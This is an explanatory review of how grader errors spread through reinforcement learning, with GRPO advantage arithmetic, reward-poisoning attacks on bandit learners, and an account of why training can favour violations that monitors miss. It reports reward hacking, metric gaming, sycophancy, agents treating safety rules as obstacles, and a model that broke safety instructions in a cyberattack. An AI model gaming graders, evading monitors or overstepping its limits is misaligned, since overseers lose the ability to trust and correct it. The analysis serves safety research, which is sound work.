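# Rare grader errors in AI training and oversight: how they spread, whether agents seek them, and what review can repair

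## Graders, their errors, and what makes an error decisive

A grader is whatever assigns a score or verdict to an AI system's output. It may be a program that compares an answer with a key, a suite of software tests, another AI model, or a person. During training, the grader's scores change the system. During oversight, its verdict determines what happens next, such as whether code goes into a product or whether a company releases a new model. Graders make mistakes in both roles. Most matter little on their own, but a few matter a great deal, for different reasons in training than in oversight.

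### The training loop

Most grading during training happens in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. On a coding problem, for example, the model writes several programs, which differ because it picks each next word partly at random. A test suite runs each program on inputs with known results and gives a reward of 1 to programs that pass all the tests and 0 to the rest. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make programs like the passing ones more probable and programs like the failing ones less probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule for choosing outputs.

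*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes this set-up for coding agents, which work through a software repository with many tool calls before tests grade the final patch. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it drew 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps. Over those five million or more graded attempts, a grader that was wrong once in ten thousand times would have made over 500 mistakes.

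The algorithm in that run, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. The result is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 8 of 16 programs pass, each passing program gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hard questions are the most likely to produce such groups. The formula also gives a wrong program that passes the tests the same advantage as a correct one in its group.

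### Kinds of grader and the way each leans

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference. It tends to err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, points out that a checker that compares strings of characters may not treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. An audit method in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses this weakness to find errors. The auditor rewrites the reference answer in an equivalent form, and if the checker rejects it, the checker has provably made a mistake, so no human needs to judge the case.

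Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect work, because a failed test exposes a definite bug while a pass means only that the tests found none. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that test coverage will get worse as problems get harder. Tests can also fail good work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place.

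AI judges can grade open-ended work that no fixed test covers, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and they tend to accept. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns reward without doing the intended task.

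Human graders are slow and expensive, but developers still use expert judgment to calibrate automatic graders. Human graders also tend to err towards accepting a model's work once the model has trained on their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators accepted more wrong answers and programs after such training than before, although the model had become no better at the task.

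These tendencies have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to; for instance, tests written by AI models mostly err by rejecting.

### Rates and types of error

Researchers decide whether a grader's verdict is wrong by comparing it with a trusted check, a slower or more expensive judgment that they treat as correct (some papers call it an oracle). Choosing the check involves deciding what counts as right. If a model is rewarded for reaching the correct number through faulty reasoning, the reward is a mistake only if the designer wanted sound reasoning. Anthropic's guide gives a similar example, a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.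 Other verdicts are contested calls, on which competent graders disagree or the grader is close to chance. The guide advises developers to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which is sensible for coding exercises but often impossible for judgments such as the quality of a research paper.

Given a trusted check, a false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the usual definitions of the rates:

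- The false positive rate is the number of wrong outputs accepted, divided by all wrong outputs.
- The false negative rate is the number of right outputs rejected, divided by all right outputs.

The denominators matter most on hard problems. Suppose a test suite accepts 2% of wrong programs and never rejects a right one. On an easy problem that the model solves 90% of the time, 10,000 attempts yield 9,000 deserved rewards and 20 undeserved ones. On a hard problem that it solves 1% of the time, the same number of attempts yields 100 deserved rewards and 198 undeserved ones. The false positive rate is the same, but on the hard problem about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong programs. For this reason, Xu and colleagues separately measure how often an accepted output is wrong.

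The rates also don't show what triggers the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and on nothing else about the question or the output. A fault that reverses one verdict in twenty, regardless of the program being graded, would be random. The policy cannot learn to trigger or avoid this fault, so the error rates stay constant through training.

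An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or the output, and so recurs. One grader that Egashira and colleagues built rejects correct arithmetic whenever the answer is in English. The rates of systematic errors can change during training, because the policy can learn to avoid or produce the property that triggers them. These errors may also affect several attempts at one problem together, whereas much of the theory assumes that each verdict's error is independent of the others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tests that assumption on 24,998 groups of eight attempts.

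An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, another grader from the same experiments accepts any output that contains the word "Certainly", which a language model can easily write every time. Many systematic false positives can't be exploited this way. The wrong programs that pass leaky tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) look like honest attempts and share no trick that the model could learn. The training evidence so far suggests that whether errors share such a trick matters more than the overall error rate.

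### Two ways for one error to be decisive

A decisive error is a single wrong judgment with a large effect. In training, this can happen because one reward can dominate what the model learns from a group. In the earlier example of a hard problem, all 16 programs deserve to fail, so the model normally learns nothing from the group. If the tests wrongly pass one program, the group's average reward becomes 1/16. That program gets an advantage of about +3.9, the highest value the formula can produce from 16 pass-or-fail rewards, while the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. The problem then trains the model only to write more programs like the wrong one. A false negative in the same position does less harm. If the tests reject the only correct program out of 16, all the rewards are zero, and the model misses a chance to learn from that program but isn't trained to imitate a wrong one.

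The effect of a lone reward depends on the algorithm. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* trains coding agents without dividing by the standard deviation, so a lone passing attempt among 16 would get an advantage of about 0.94, against 0.5 for each passing attempt when half of them pass. The lone attempt's advantage is still larger, but less than twice as large, whereas with the division it would be nearly four times as large. An error that rewards a shortcut can also reinforce itself in later training, which a random error does not. Xu and colleagues describe rewarded false positives as attractors: a shortcut that earned reward becomes more probable, appears more often among the next attempts, and passes the same incomplete tests again.

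An error can also be decisive without affecting learning, if the verdict settles a choice that is hard to reverse. The main example is the decision to release a model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. That research produces an overall assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. An assessment that is too optimistic could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw, whereas in most sciences later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that this research includes tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed.

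Developers may present such an assessment as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Whoever accepts or rejects the safety case acts as a grader, and a false positive means approving an unsafe system. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers cannot wait for the most severe harms to happen before choosing precautions. Waiting to see whether an approved system causes harm is therefore a poor substitute for judging the safety case correctly.

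People who use AI agents make smaller decisions of this kind all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval request, without warning, showed a clearly dangerous command. Most of them approved it, though nothing dangerous ran because only the text of the request had been changed. The harm from such a mistake depends on the command. Anthropic grades it on a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The company now has an automatic classifier review commands by default, but it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which requires closer reading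 than most of the testers gave.

### Low and high stakes

The scratch file and the source code illustrate a more general difference between low and high stakes. In *low stakes alignment*, a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or handful of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. This requires developers to be able to collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes setting, one decision or a handful can matter greatly, even if the system behaves well on average.

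Formally, let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision then shrinks as the system keeps running. The bound is useful only if ρk, roughly the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if each decision can cost at most $1 and retraining lags by 1,000 decisions, about $1,000 can be lost before retraining catches up. But the average loss over the other 999 decisions hardly matters if one of them can cost $10 million.

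Stakes therefore depend on the setting, and developers can partly choose them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical research agent that works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider it plausible that this is a low-stakes context, partly because the resets limit how many coordinated actions the agent can take. A safety argument that relies on low stakes can still hold if a small proportion of outputs are bad.

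Low stakes, however, give only limited protection against a bad grader. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect training objective, and retraining corrects a system only if the new scores are right. If the grader has a systematic error, each round of retraining can teach the error again. Christiano also warns that many small changes that nobody understands can lead to a bad outcome without any single dramatic decision. So a grader's error can be decisive because of its effect on what the system learns, even where no single action by the system could do much damage.

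Anyone who relies on graders faces three questions. The first is how a wrong judgment spreads, and when later judgments dilute it instead of amplifying it. The second is whether agents seek out the cases a grader gets wrong. They might do so because training has rewarded them for reaching those cases, or because they choose their behaviour according to beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. The third is what review can repair, and three kinds of review might help. In an appeal, a party to the decision asks for a second judgment, or a particular verdict triggers one. With redundancy, several graders judge the same output. In replay review, someone re-examines a recorded judgment later, with more time or information, and corrects its effects. Replay review comes too late to prevent a source code leak, but a developer can go back to the record of a mistaken training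 reward.

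## What theory says one wrong reward does to a learner

In GRPO, the effect of a wrong reward depends on the rewards around it, because the algorithm scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. If k of the G attempts in a group pass, the advantage formula simplifies to √((G − k)/k) for each pass and −√(k/(G − k)) for each failure. Groups of 16 give these values:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Each pass, without dividing by the standard deviation |
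|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

The formula magnifies whichever verdict is in the minority, right or wrong, so it magnifies a lone false negative on an easy problem as well as a lone false positive on a hard one. If 15 attempts pass and the grader wrongly rejects the sixteenth, that correct attempt gets −3.87.

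When every program in a group gets the same reward, the model doesn't change, even if the verdicts are wrong. If all 16 programs in a group are wrong, accepting just one of them therefore has the largest effect the formula allows, while accepting all 16 has none.

Much of the magnification comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the result a difficulty bias, and the Dr. GRPO variant of the algorithm omits the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that the division gives the least weight to evenly split problems, which carry the most information.

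On average, the division has a smaller effect than the extreme cases suggest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that in very large groups, the division weights a problem with pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). That weight is 2 when half the attempts pass and about 32 when one in a thousand does. Real groups are too small to reach 32, and a single pass among 16 attempts gives a weight of only 4.1. Across five training runs with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found an average weight of 2.84 on the problems it classed as unlearnable and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%.

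### How many rewards go to wrong outputs

The size of each push matters less if wrong rewards are scarce, and that depends on how hard the problem is. Let a be the share of attempts that are correct, and let FP and FN stand for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

share of rewards that are wrong = FP(1 − a) / [FP(1 − a) + (1 − FN)a]

Suppose a grader has a false positive rate of 1% and never rejects a correct attempt. If half of 1,000 attempts are correct, the grader gives 500 deserved rewards and 5 undeserved ones, so about 1% of the rewards are wrong. If only one of the 1,000 is correct, it gives 1 deserved reward and about 10 undeserved ones, so about 91% are wrong. Deserved and undeserved rewards are equal in number when the model's success rate roughly equals the grader's false positive rate.

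On the hard problem, a developer who trained the model to imitate the rewarded outputs would be teaching it mostly wrong answers. Reinforcement learning gives a different result because it also uses the unrewarded outputs.

### Why random errors mostly cancel

Suppose the errors are random, so that every correct attempt has the same chance of a reward and so does every wrong one. A correct attempt then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong attempt earns FP. The average over all attempts is FP + J·a, where

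J = 1 − FP − FN

Subtracting that average leaves J(1 − a) for a correct attempt and −J·a for a wrong one. A perfect grader would give 1 − a and −a. Random errors therefore multiply both numbers by J, which shrinks them but keeps their signs as long as J is positive. J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a grader that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones.

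On the hard problem, the penalties for wrong attempts that fail more than cancel the rewards for wrong attempts that pass. Of 1,000 attempts, one correct attempt and 10 wrong ones pass, so the average reward is 0.011. After subtracting this average, the correct attempt gets about +0.99 and the 10 wrong attempts that pass get about +9.9 in total. The 989 wrong attempts that fail get −0.011 each, or about −10.9 in total. Wrong attempts as a class therefore end up at about −1, although they collected ten times as many rewards as the correct one.

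Gupta and Joshi note that the scaling by J is exact only for algorithms that subtract the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. False positives on a hard problem make the rewards more varied, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks every advantage. In very large groups, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts would fall from 31.6 to 9.5 on the hard problem, even though J is 0.99. In groups of 16, it would fall from 3.86 to 3.68, or about 5%.

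### Training as natural selection

*Rate or Fate?* extends this arithmetic to a whole training run. Its model sorts the attempts at a problem into a few recurring ways of reasoning, some right and some wrong, and treats training as natural selection among them. Ways of reasoning that earn more than the average become more common, and the others become rarer. If p is the share of attempts that are wrong, the simplest version of the model is:

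rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

- If J > 0, the wrong share falls towards zero and the model learns the task.
- If J = 0, the wrong share has no tendency to rise or fall, and only chance moves it.
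- If J < 0, the wrong share grows until wrong answers take over.

In the first regime, random errors affect how fast the learner improves but not where it ends up. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. In coding experiments with randomly flipped verdicts, accuracy rose when J was clearly positive and collapsed when it was negative.

The model also predicts that learning is very slow on hard problems. Even with a perfect grader, the wrong share falls about 4,000 times more slowly when one attempt in a thousand is correct than when half are. If the learner never produces a correct attempt, there is none for selection to favor.

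This optimistic picture must be reconciled with the 91% figure. The equation describes the expected update, an average over unlimited attempts, whereas a real run sees 16 at a time. On the hard problem, only 1.6% of these groups of 16 contain a correct attempt, while about 15% contain a false positive. About 90% of the groups that produce any learning signal contain no correct attempt, so a typical update on such a problem rewards a wrong answer.

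Most of these updates do little lasting harm if the errors are random. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so in a group of wrong attempts, the wrongly accepted one gains what the others lose. The update mainly moves probability from some wrong answers to others. The accepted answer doesn't keep its gain either, because the grader rejects it with 99% probability the next time the model produces it. This grader accepts every correct attempt.

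The argument holds only if there are enough repetitions for luck to even out. *Rate or Fate?* compares the remaining randomness to genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequency that matter most in small populations. In the paper's model, this randomness grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the square root of the group size. A short run with a high learning rate could therefore end up in the wrong place even though the expected update points the right way. It could also make a rare correct method so improbable that the learner effectively stops producing it.

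### What a penalty for drifting changes

Many training runs also include a penalty equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. Under that policy, the odds between any two outputs equal their starting odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β).

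With this penalty, random errors do affect the end point. The average reward difference between a right and a wrong output is J instead of 1, so training multiplies the odds of a right output by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and one output in a thousand is right at the start. With a perfect grader, the odds are multiplied by about 22,000, and the share of right outputs rises to about 96%. With a J of 0.5, the odds are multiplied by only 148, and the share stops at about 13%, however long training continues. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise concludes that under a fixed penalty, noise leads to a worse final policy as well as slower progress.

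*Noise-corrected GRPO* proposes estimating the two error rates and correcting for them. For example, replacing each reward r with (r − FP)/J, where FP is the false positive rate and J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, restores an average of 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones. The standard deviation in ordinary GRPO needs a separate adjustment. Like the rest of this theory, the correction assumes that the same two error rates apply to every output.

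### When errors depend on the output

That assumption fails for systematic errors. Their rates can shift as the model learns, so J measured at the start of training may be a poor guide to its value at the end.

Two hypothetical graders both accept every correct output and 1% of wrong ones, so both start with a J of 0.99. The first makes its false positives at random, so any particular wrong method fails 99% of the time and the learner abandons it. The second accepts every output that contains a certain trick, which 1% of wrong outputs contain at first, and rejects all other wrong outputs. The trick always passes, so it earns the same reward as a correct method.

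On the hard problem, the trick starts out ten times as common as the correct answer. Under a KL penalty, *GARDO*'s formula multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at ten to one. Once the rejected outputs have almost disappeared, about 91% of what the model produces is wrong, which matches the share of rewards that went to wrong outputs at the start. Without the penalty, the more common of two equally rewarded methods eventually displaces the other in the equations of *Rate or Fate?*, so the trick takes over completely. By then the grader accepts every wrong output the model produces, and J has fallen to zero.

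*Rate or Fate?* allows error rates to change over time, but its equation for p gives all wrong methods the same chance of passing. Egashira and colleagues therefore also consider how often the trigger appears before training and what they call its conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect grader would give to outputs containing the trigger. If the conditional advantage is positive, the trigger tends to accompany correct work, and rewarding it does less damage than rewarding a trigger that accompanies mistakes.

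### Errors a learner cannot detect

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study how badly a learner can do when errors are not random. Their agent moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward. The two rewards agree in most states but differ in corrupt ones. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

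Everitt and colleagues' first result assumes nothing about which states are corrupt or how. Without such assumptions, every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match. The robot observes the same numbers in both, so it can't tell whether the shower's reward is real or an error. The more true reward it earns in one world, the less it earns in the other. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knows which world it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

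The second result assumes a much easier task. The agent can reach every state and stay there, high true rewards are plentiful, and as few as two states are corrupt. But an agent that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 0.99 out of a possible 1. This happens when one corrupt state has the highest observed reward but the lowest true reward, and the other corrupt state is the best one but looks poor. The agent explores, then stays in the overrated state. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly, because nothing it observes shows which states are corrupt.

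Two corrupt states differ from two wrong judgments because the error in this model is permanent, and the agent collects it again at every step. The agent also learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it can't check an overrated state from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues show that removing this restriction can solve the problem. If at most q states give corrupt readings, an agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can observe each state either from one known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, for instance, observations from five states guarantee a correct majority. This works for faulty sensors, whose failures depend on where the agent is. Everitt and colleagues say that other errors, such as human misjudgments, probably need different assumptions.

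Later work considers where the learner starts, which these worst cases leave out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect over a limited period of training. The guarantee is weak for long runs because the required improbability grows exponentially with training time. The paper also shows that wrongly withholding reward from a mediocre output can speed up learning if the model produces that output more often than the best one, since training might otherwise stall at the mediocre one.

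Shang and colleagues assume a simplified policy, a single problem and exact gradients. With exact gradients, each update averages over all possible outputs, weighted by their probability, so a rare false positive has very little weight. In a real group of 16, that output usually doesn't appear, but if it does and is the only one to pass, it gets the full 3.87.

### Steering a learner with a few altered rewards

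In a different worst case, an opponent chooses when the errors occur. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. A bandit learner repeatedly picks one of several options, observes a noisy reward, and gradually settles on the option with the best average. An attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose an inferior target option almost every time.

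The attacker alters rewards only when the learner tries an option other than the target, lowering the reward just enough to push that option's recorded average below the target's. The learner then rarely tries the option again, so the attacker rarely needs to act, and the total size of the alterations grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the target's rewards instead would require an alteration nearly every time the learner chose it, so the total would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

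In one simulation of 10,000 rounds, the learner chose the inferior option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. In another simulation, which used a different learning algorithm and ran for 10 million rounds, the learner chose the inferior option in all but two rounds under attack and 156 times without it. The attacker alters a reward only when the learner picks another option, so at most two altered rewards determined almost 10 million choices. Most of the alteration came near the beginning.

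These results require an attacker who watches the learner and can change a reward by any amount, and Jun and colleagues leave bounded rewards to future work. An ordinary grader does not time its mistakes, and a pass-or-fail verdict can be off by at most 1. Bandit learners also keep a running average for each option, so one extreme early reward can distort that average for a long time. GRPO keeps no such average and compares each group afresh, so an old error persists only through the change it made to the model. The attack therefore shows what a few well-placed errors can do to a learner that keeps running averages, but it gives no estimate of what accidental errors usually do.

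*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) later reduced the total change to rewards that an attacker needs against UCB, a popular bandit algorithm, to roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. It also proved the first lower bound on the total change such attacks require. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends reward poisoning to learners designed for the case where an opponent sets the rewards. Jun and colleagues mention concurrent work on a bandit algorithm that resists corrupted rewards, but that work assumes the attacker commits to the alterations before seeing the learner's choice.

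### Extreme errors under a KL penalty

A grader's errors can do damage even without an opponent if its scores are unlimited. Developers who train on a learned reward model often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from its errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and find that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Extreme values of a light-tailed error become rare at least exponentially fast, while those of a heavy-tailed error become rare more slowly.

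Suppose the grader overrates an output from the starting model by more than t with probability 1/t². It then overrates one output in a million by more than 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average reward by at least 10 at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that produces outputs overrated by a million, once in every 100,000 attempts, gains as much reward at a divergence of about 0.00015. The divergence needed for the same gain shrinks toward zero as the errors get rarer and larger. Almost all of the policy's outputs are the same as before, so it is no more useful. If the probability fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 however extreme the outputs were.

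Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies that earn arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the starting model and being no more useful than it, though training might not find them. When errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty on divergence makes the best policy arbitrarily useful, provided usefulness has no upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues think the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of usefulness.

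They also examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme scores found little. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have required a divergence of more than 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

The problem does not arise when rewards are bounded, as they are with pass-or-fail graders. GRPO also limits any single score by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 where the other 15 outputs get a reward of zero, an output with a reward of a million gets a score of 3.87, the same as if its reward were 1. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it has no such limit.

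For unbounded rewards, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probability. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first and then takes the logarithm, so a huge increase in the probability of a few outputs counts for much more. In the example above, the Rényi divergence is about 4.6 for both policies, so the policy with more extreme errors no longer gets a smaller penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails that thin out faster than the one in the example, limiting this divergence also limits how far errors can inflate the reward. In their experiments, including tests with artificial heavy-tailed rewards and searches for text that fools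 a reward model, the new penalty reduced extreme scores and kept the reward closer to true quality than the KL penalty did.

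## What theory says about seeking doubtful judgments

A learner can come across a grader's mistakes by chance, but training can also push it towards cases where mistakes are likely. How strongly training does this depends on the reward the learner would get for honest work instead.

### When a doubtful path pays

Suppose an agent can approach a task in two ways. On the honest path, it succeeds with probability p and earns a reward of 1. On the doubtful path, it does something that deserves no reward, such as submitting a plausible guess that the grader can't check. The grader wrongly accepts this work with probability q, which also earns a reward of 1. With probability d, a monitor detects the violation and the agent loses a penalty c. Otherwise the agent gets nothing. The doubtful path has the higher expected reward if

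q − dc > p

For example, let p = 0.2, q = 0.3, d = 0.1 and c = 0.5. The doubtful path earns an average reward of 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the honest path, a difference of 0.05. If the agent has no chance of succeeding honestly, p is 0 and the difference grows to 0.25. On an easy task where p is 0.9, the doubtful path would earn less than the honest one even without a monitor.

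Hard tasks also need stronger deterrents. With these numbers, a penalty of 1 removes the gain when p is 0.2, but removing it takes a penalty of 3 when p is 0. If the penalty stays at 0.5, the monitor would have to catch 20% of violations when p is 0.2 and 60% when p is 0.

The comparison changes if the agent can tell that an honest attempt has failed and then try the doubtful path. At that point, p is effectively zero for the rest of the task. The fallback adds (1 − p)(q − dc) to the expected reward. When p is 0.2, this is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which doubles the expected reward. On an easy task where p is 0.9, it adds only 0.025. *OPAL* (2026) had coding agents speed up libraries of computer-checked proofs. All three cases of metric gaming that its audit rule caught came from the hardest project, which fits this pattern, though three cases are very few.

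None of this requires the agent to calculate anything. The condition resembles the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which a rational offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. *Alignment as equilibrium design* draws this comparison but applies it to the behaviours that training reinforces, without assuming that a language model deliberates. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio likewise uses "seek" as shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. Bengio expects larger models with more training to be better at finding actions that earn high reward.

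Training can reinforce the doubtful path only if the learner tries it at least occasionally. If a share s of attempts takes that path, its average advantage is (1 − s)(q − dc − p) before any division by the standard deviation. When the path is rare, this is close to q − dc − p, the full difference in expected reward.

### Why a larger penalty is not always enough

In principle, a developer could make any detectable violation unprofitable by raising c. False alarms limit how far this can go. If the monitor also flags honest attempts with probability f, the doubtful path pays when

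q − p > (d − f)c

Suppose the monitor flags honest work at a rate f of 0.02 and the agent can't succeed honestly. The penalty must then reach 3.75 before the honest path does as well as the doubtful one. At that penalty an honest attempt loses 0.075 on average, so the agent would do better not to attempt the task. If violations look so much like honest work that the monitor flags both equally often, no penalty removes the gain from violating.

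Group-relative scoring also caps the effect of a huge penalty, just as it caps that of a huge reward, because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, one penalty of 100 shrinks the difference in advantage between the other passing and failing attempts to about 0.04. The model then learns from that group to avoid the flagged behaviour but learns almost nothing about the task.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of agent copies under selection. In some generations following a rule succeeds, and in others ignoring it to finish the task succeeds. If following the rule succeeds 80% of the time and unsuccessful instances leave no copies, the population grows fastest when 80% of its members comply. If an unsuccessful violation instead leaves half of its copies in place, the best share falls to 60%. Penalties that remove only part of the gain from violations therefore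 lead selection to favour more of them, and the effect grows as the penalty weakens.

Uneven checking can draw a learner toward outputs that are checked less, even when its outputs are truthful. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) considers a company that advertises its model as more precise than it is, and users who are more likely to check a report that surprises them. A check can expose the model's imprecision even if the report is honest, so reports close to what users already believe become more attractive, and the result is sycophancy. In the paper's equations, the weight on each report is multiplied by exp(−D₀α), where α is the probability of a check and D₀ is the loss from a check. If D₀ is 2, a report checked half the time keeps 37% of its weight, while one checked a tenth of the time keeps 82%.

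### What training against a monitor selects for

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentives of agents that have tasks to complete and safety rules to follow. An agent receives a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. The paper addresses why a model capable enough to carry out the 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, acted against safety instructions it appeared to understand.

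Baum's explanation is that an agent can treat a safety rule as evidence of what the developer intends or as an obstacle between itself and its reward. An agent that treats "do not access outside systems" as evidence would also avoid indirect ways of getting access, while one that treats it as an obstacle would avoid only the breaches that the monitor is likely to catch. When violations earn more reward than compliance even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle.

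Training can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the grader never evaluates the reasoning. When an attempt earns a high reward, the update makes the whole attempt more likely, including the reasoning before the action. If an agent violates a rule more often after concluding that the rule doesn't apply, and the violation earns a high reward, training reinforces that conclusion whether or not it is true.

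Baum doubts that separate alignment training would fix this. An agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to follow safety rules in the first and break them in the second, which earns the most reward in both. It could then explain the rules well when asked and still fail to apply them during a task.

More training can also make the same monitor less useful. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of conspicuous violations and 10% of subtle ones, while the other numbers stay as in the first example. Conspicuous violations then earn 0.1 on average, honest work 0.2 and subtle violations 0.25. If nine in ten violations are conspicuous at the start, the monitor catches 37% of all violations. Training makes conspicuous violations rarer and subtle ones more common, until the monitor catches only about 10%. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing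 Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, also warn that monitors useful early in training may later become unable to detect reward hacking.

A better monitor helps for a while. If it caught 30% of subtle violations, those violations would earn 0.15 and honest work would again earn more. But the agent could still gain from any equally successful violation that the monitor catches less than 20% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues more generally that adding monitors to an answer checker only redefines the reward, and training then maximises the new one. Baum calls this a cat-and-mouse game that developers may have to win every time if AI systems can cause major harm.

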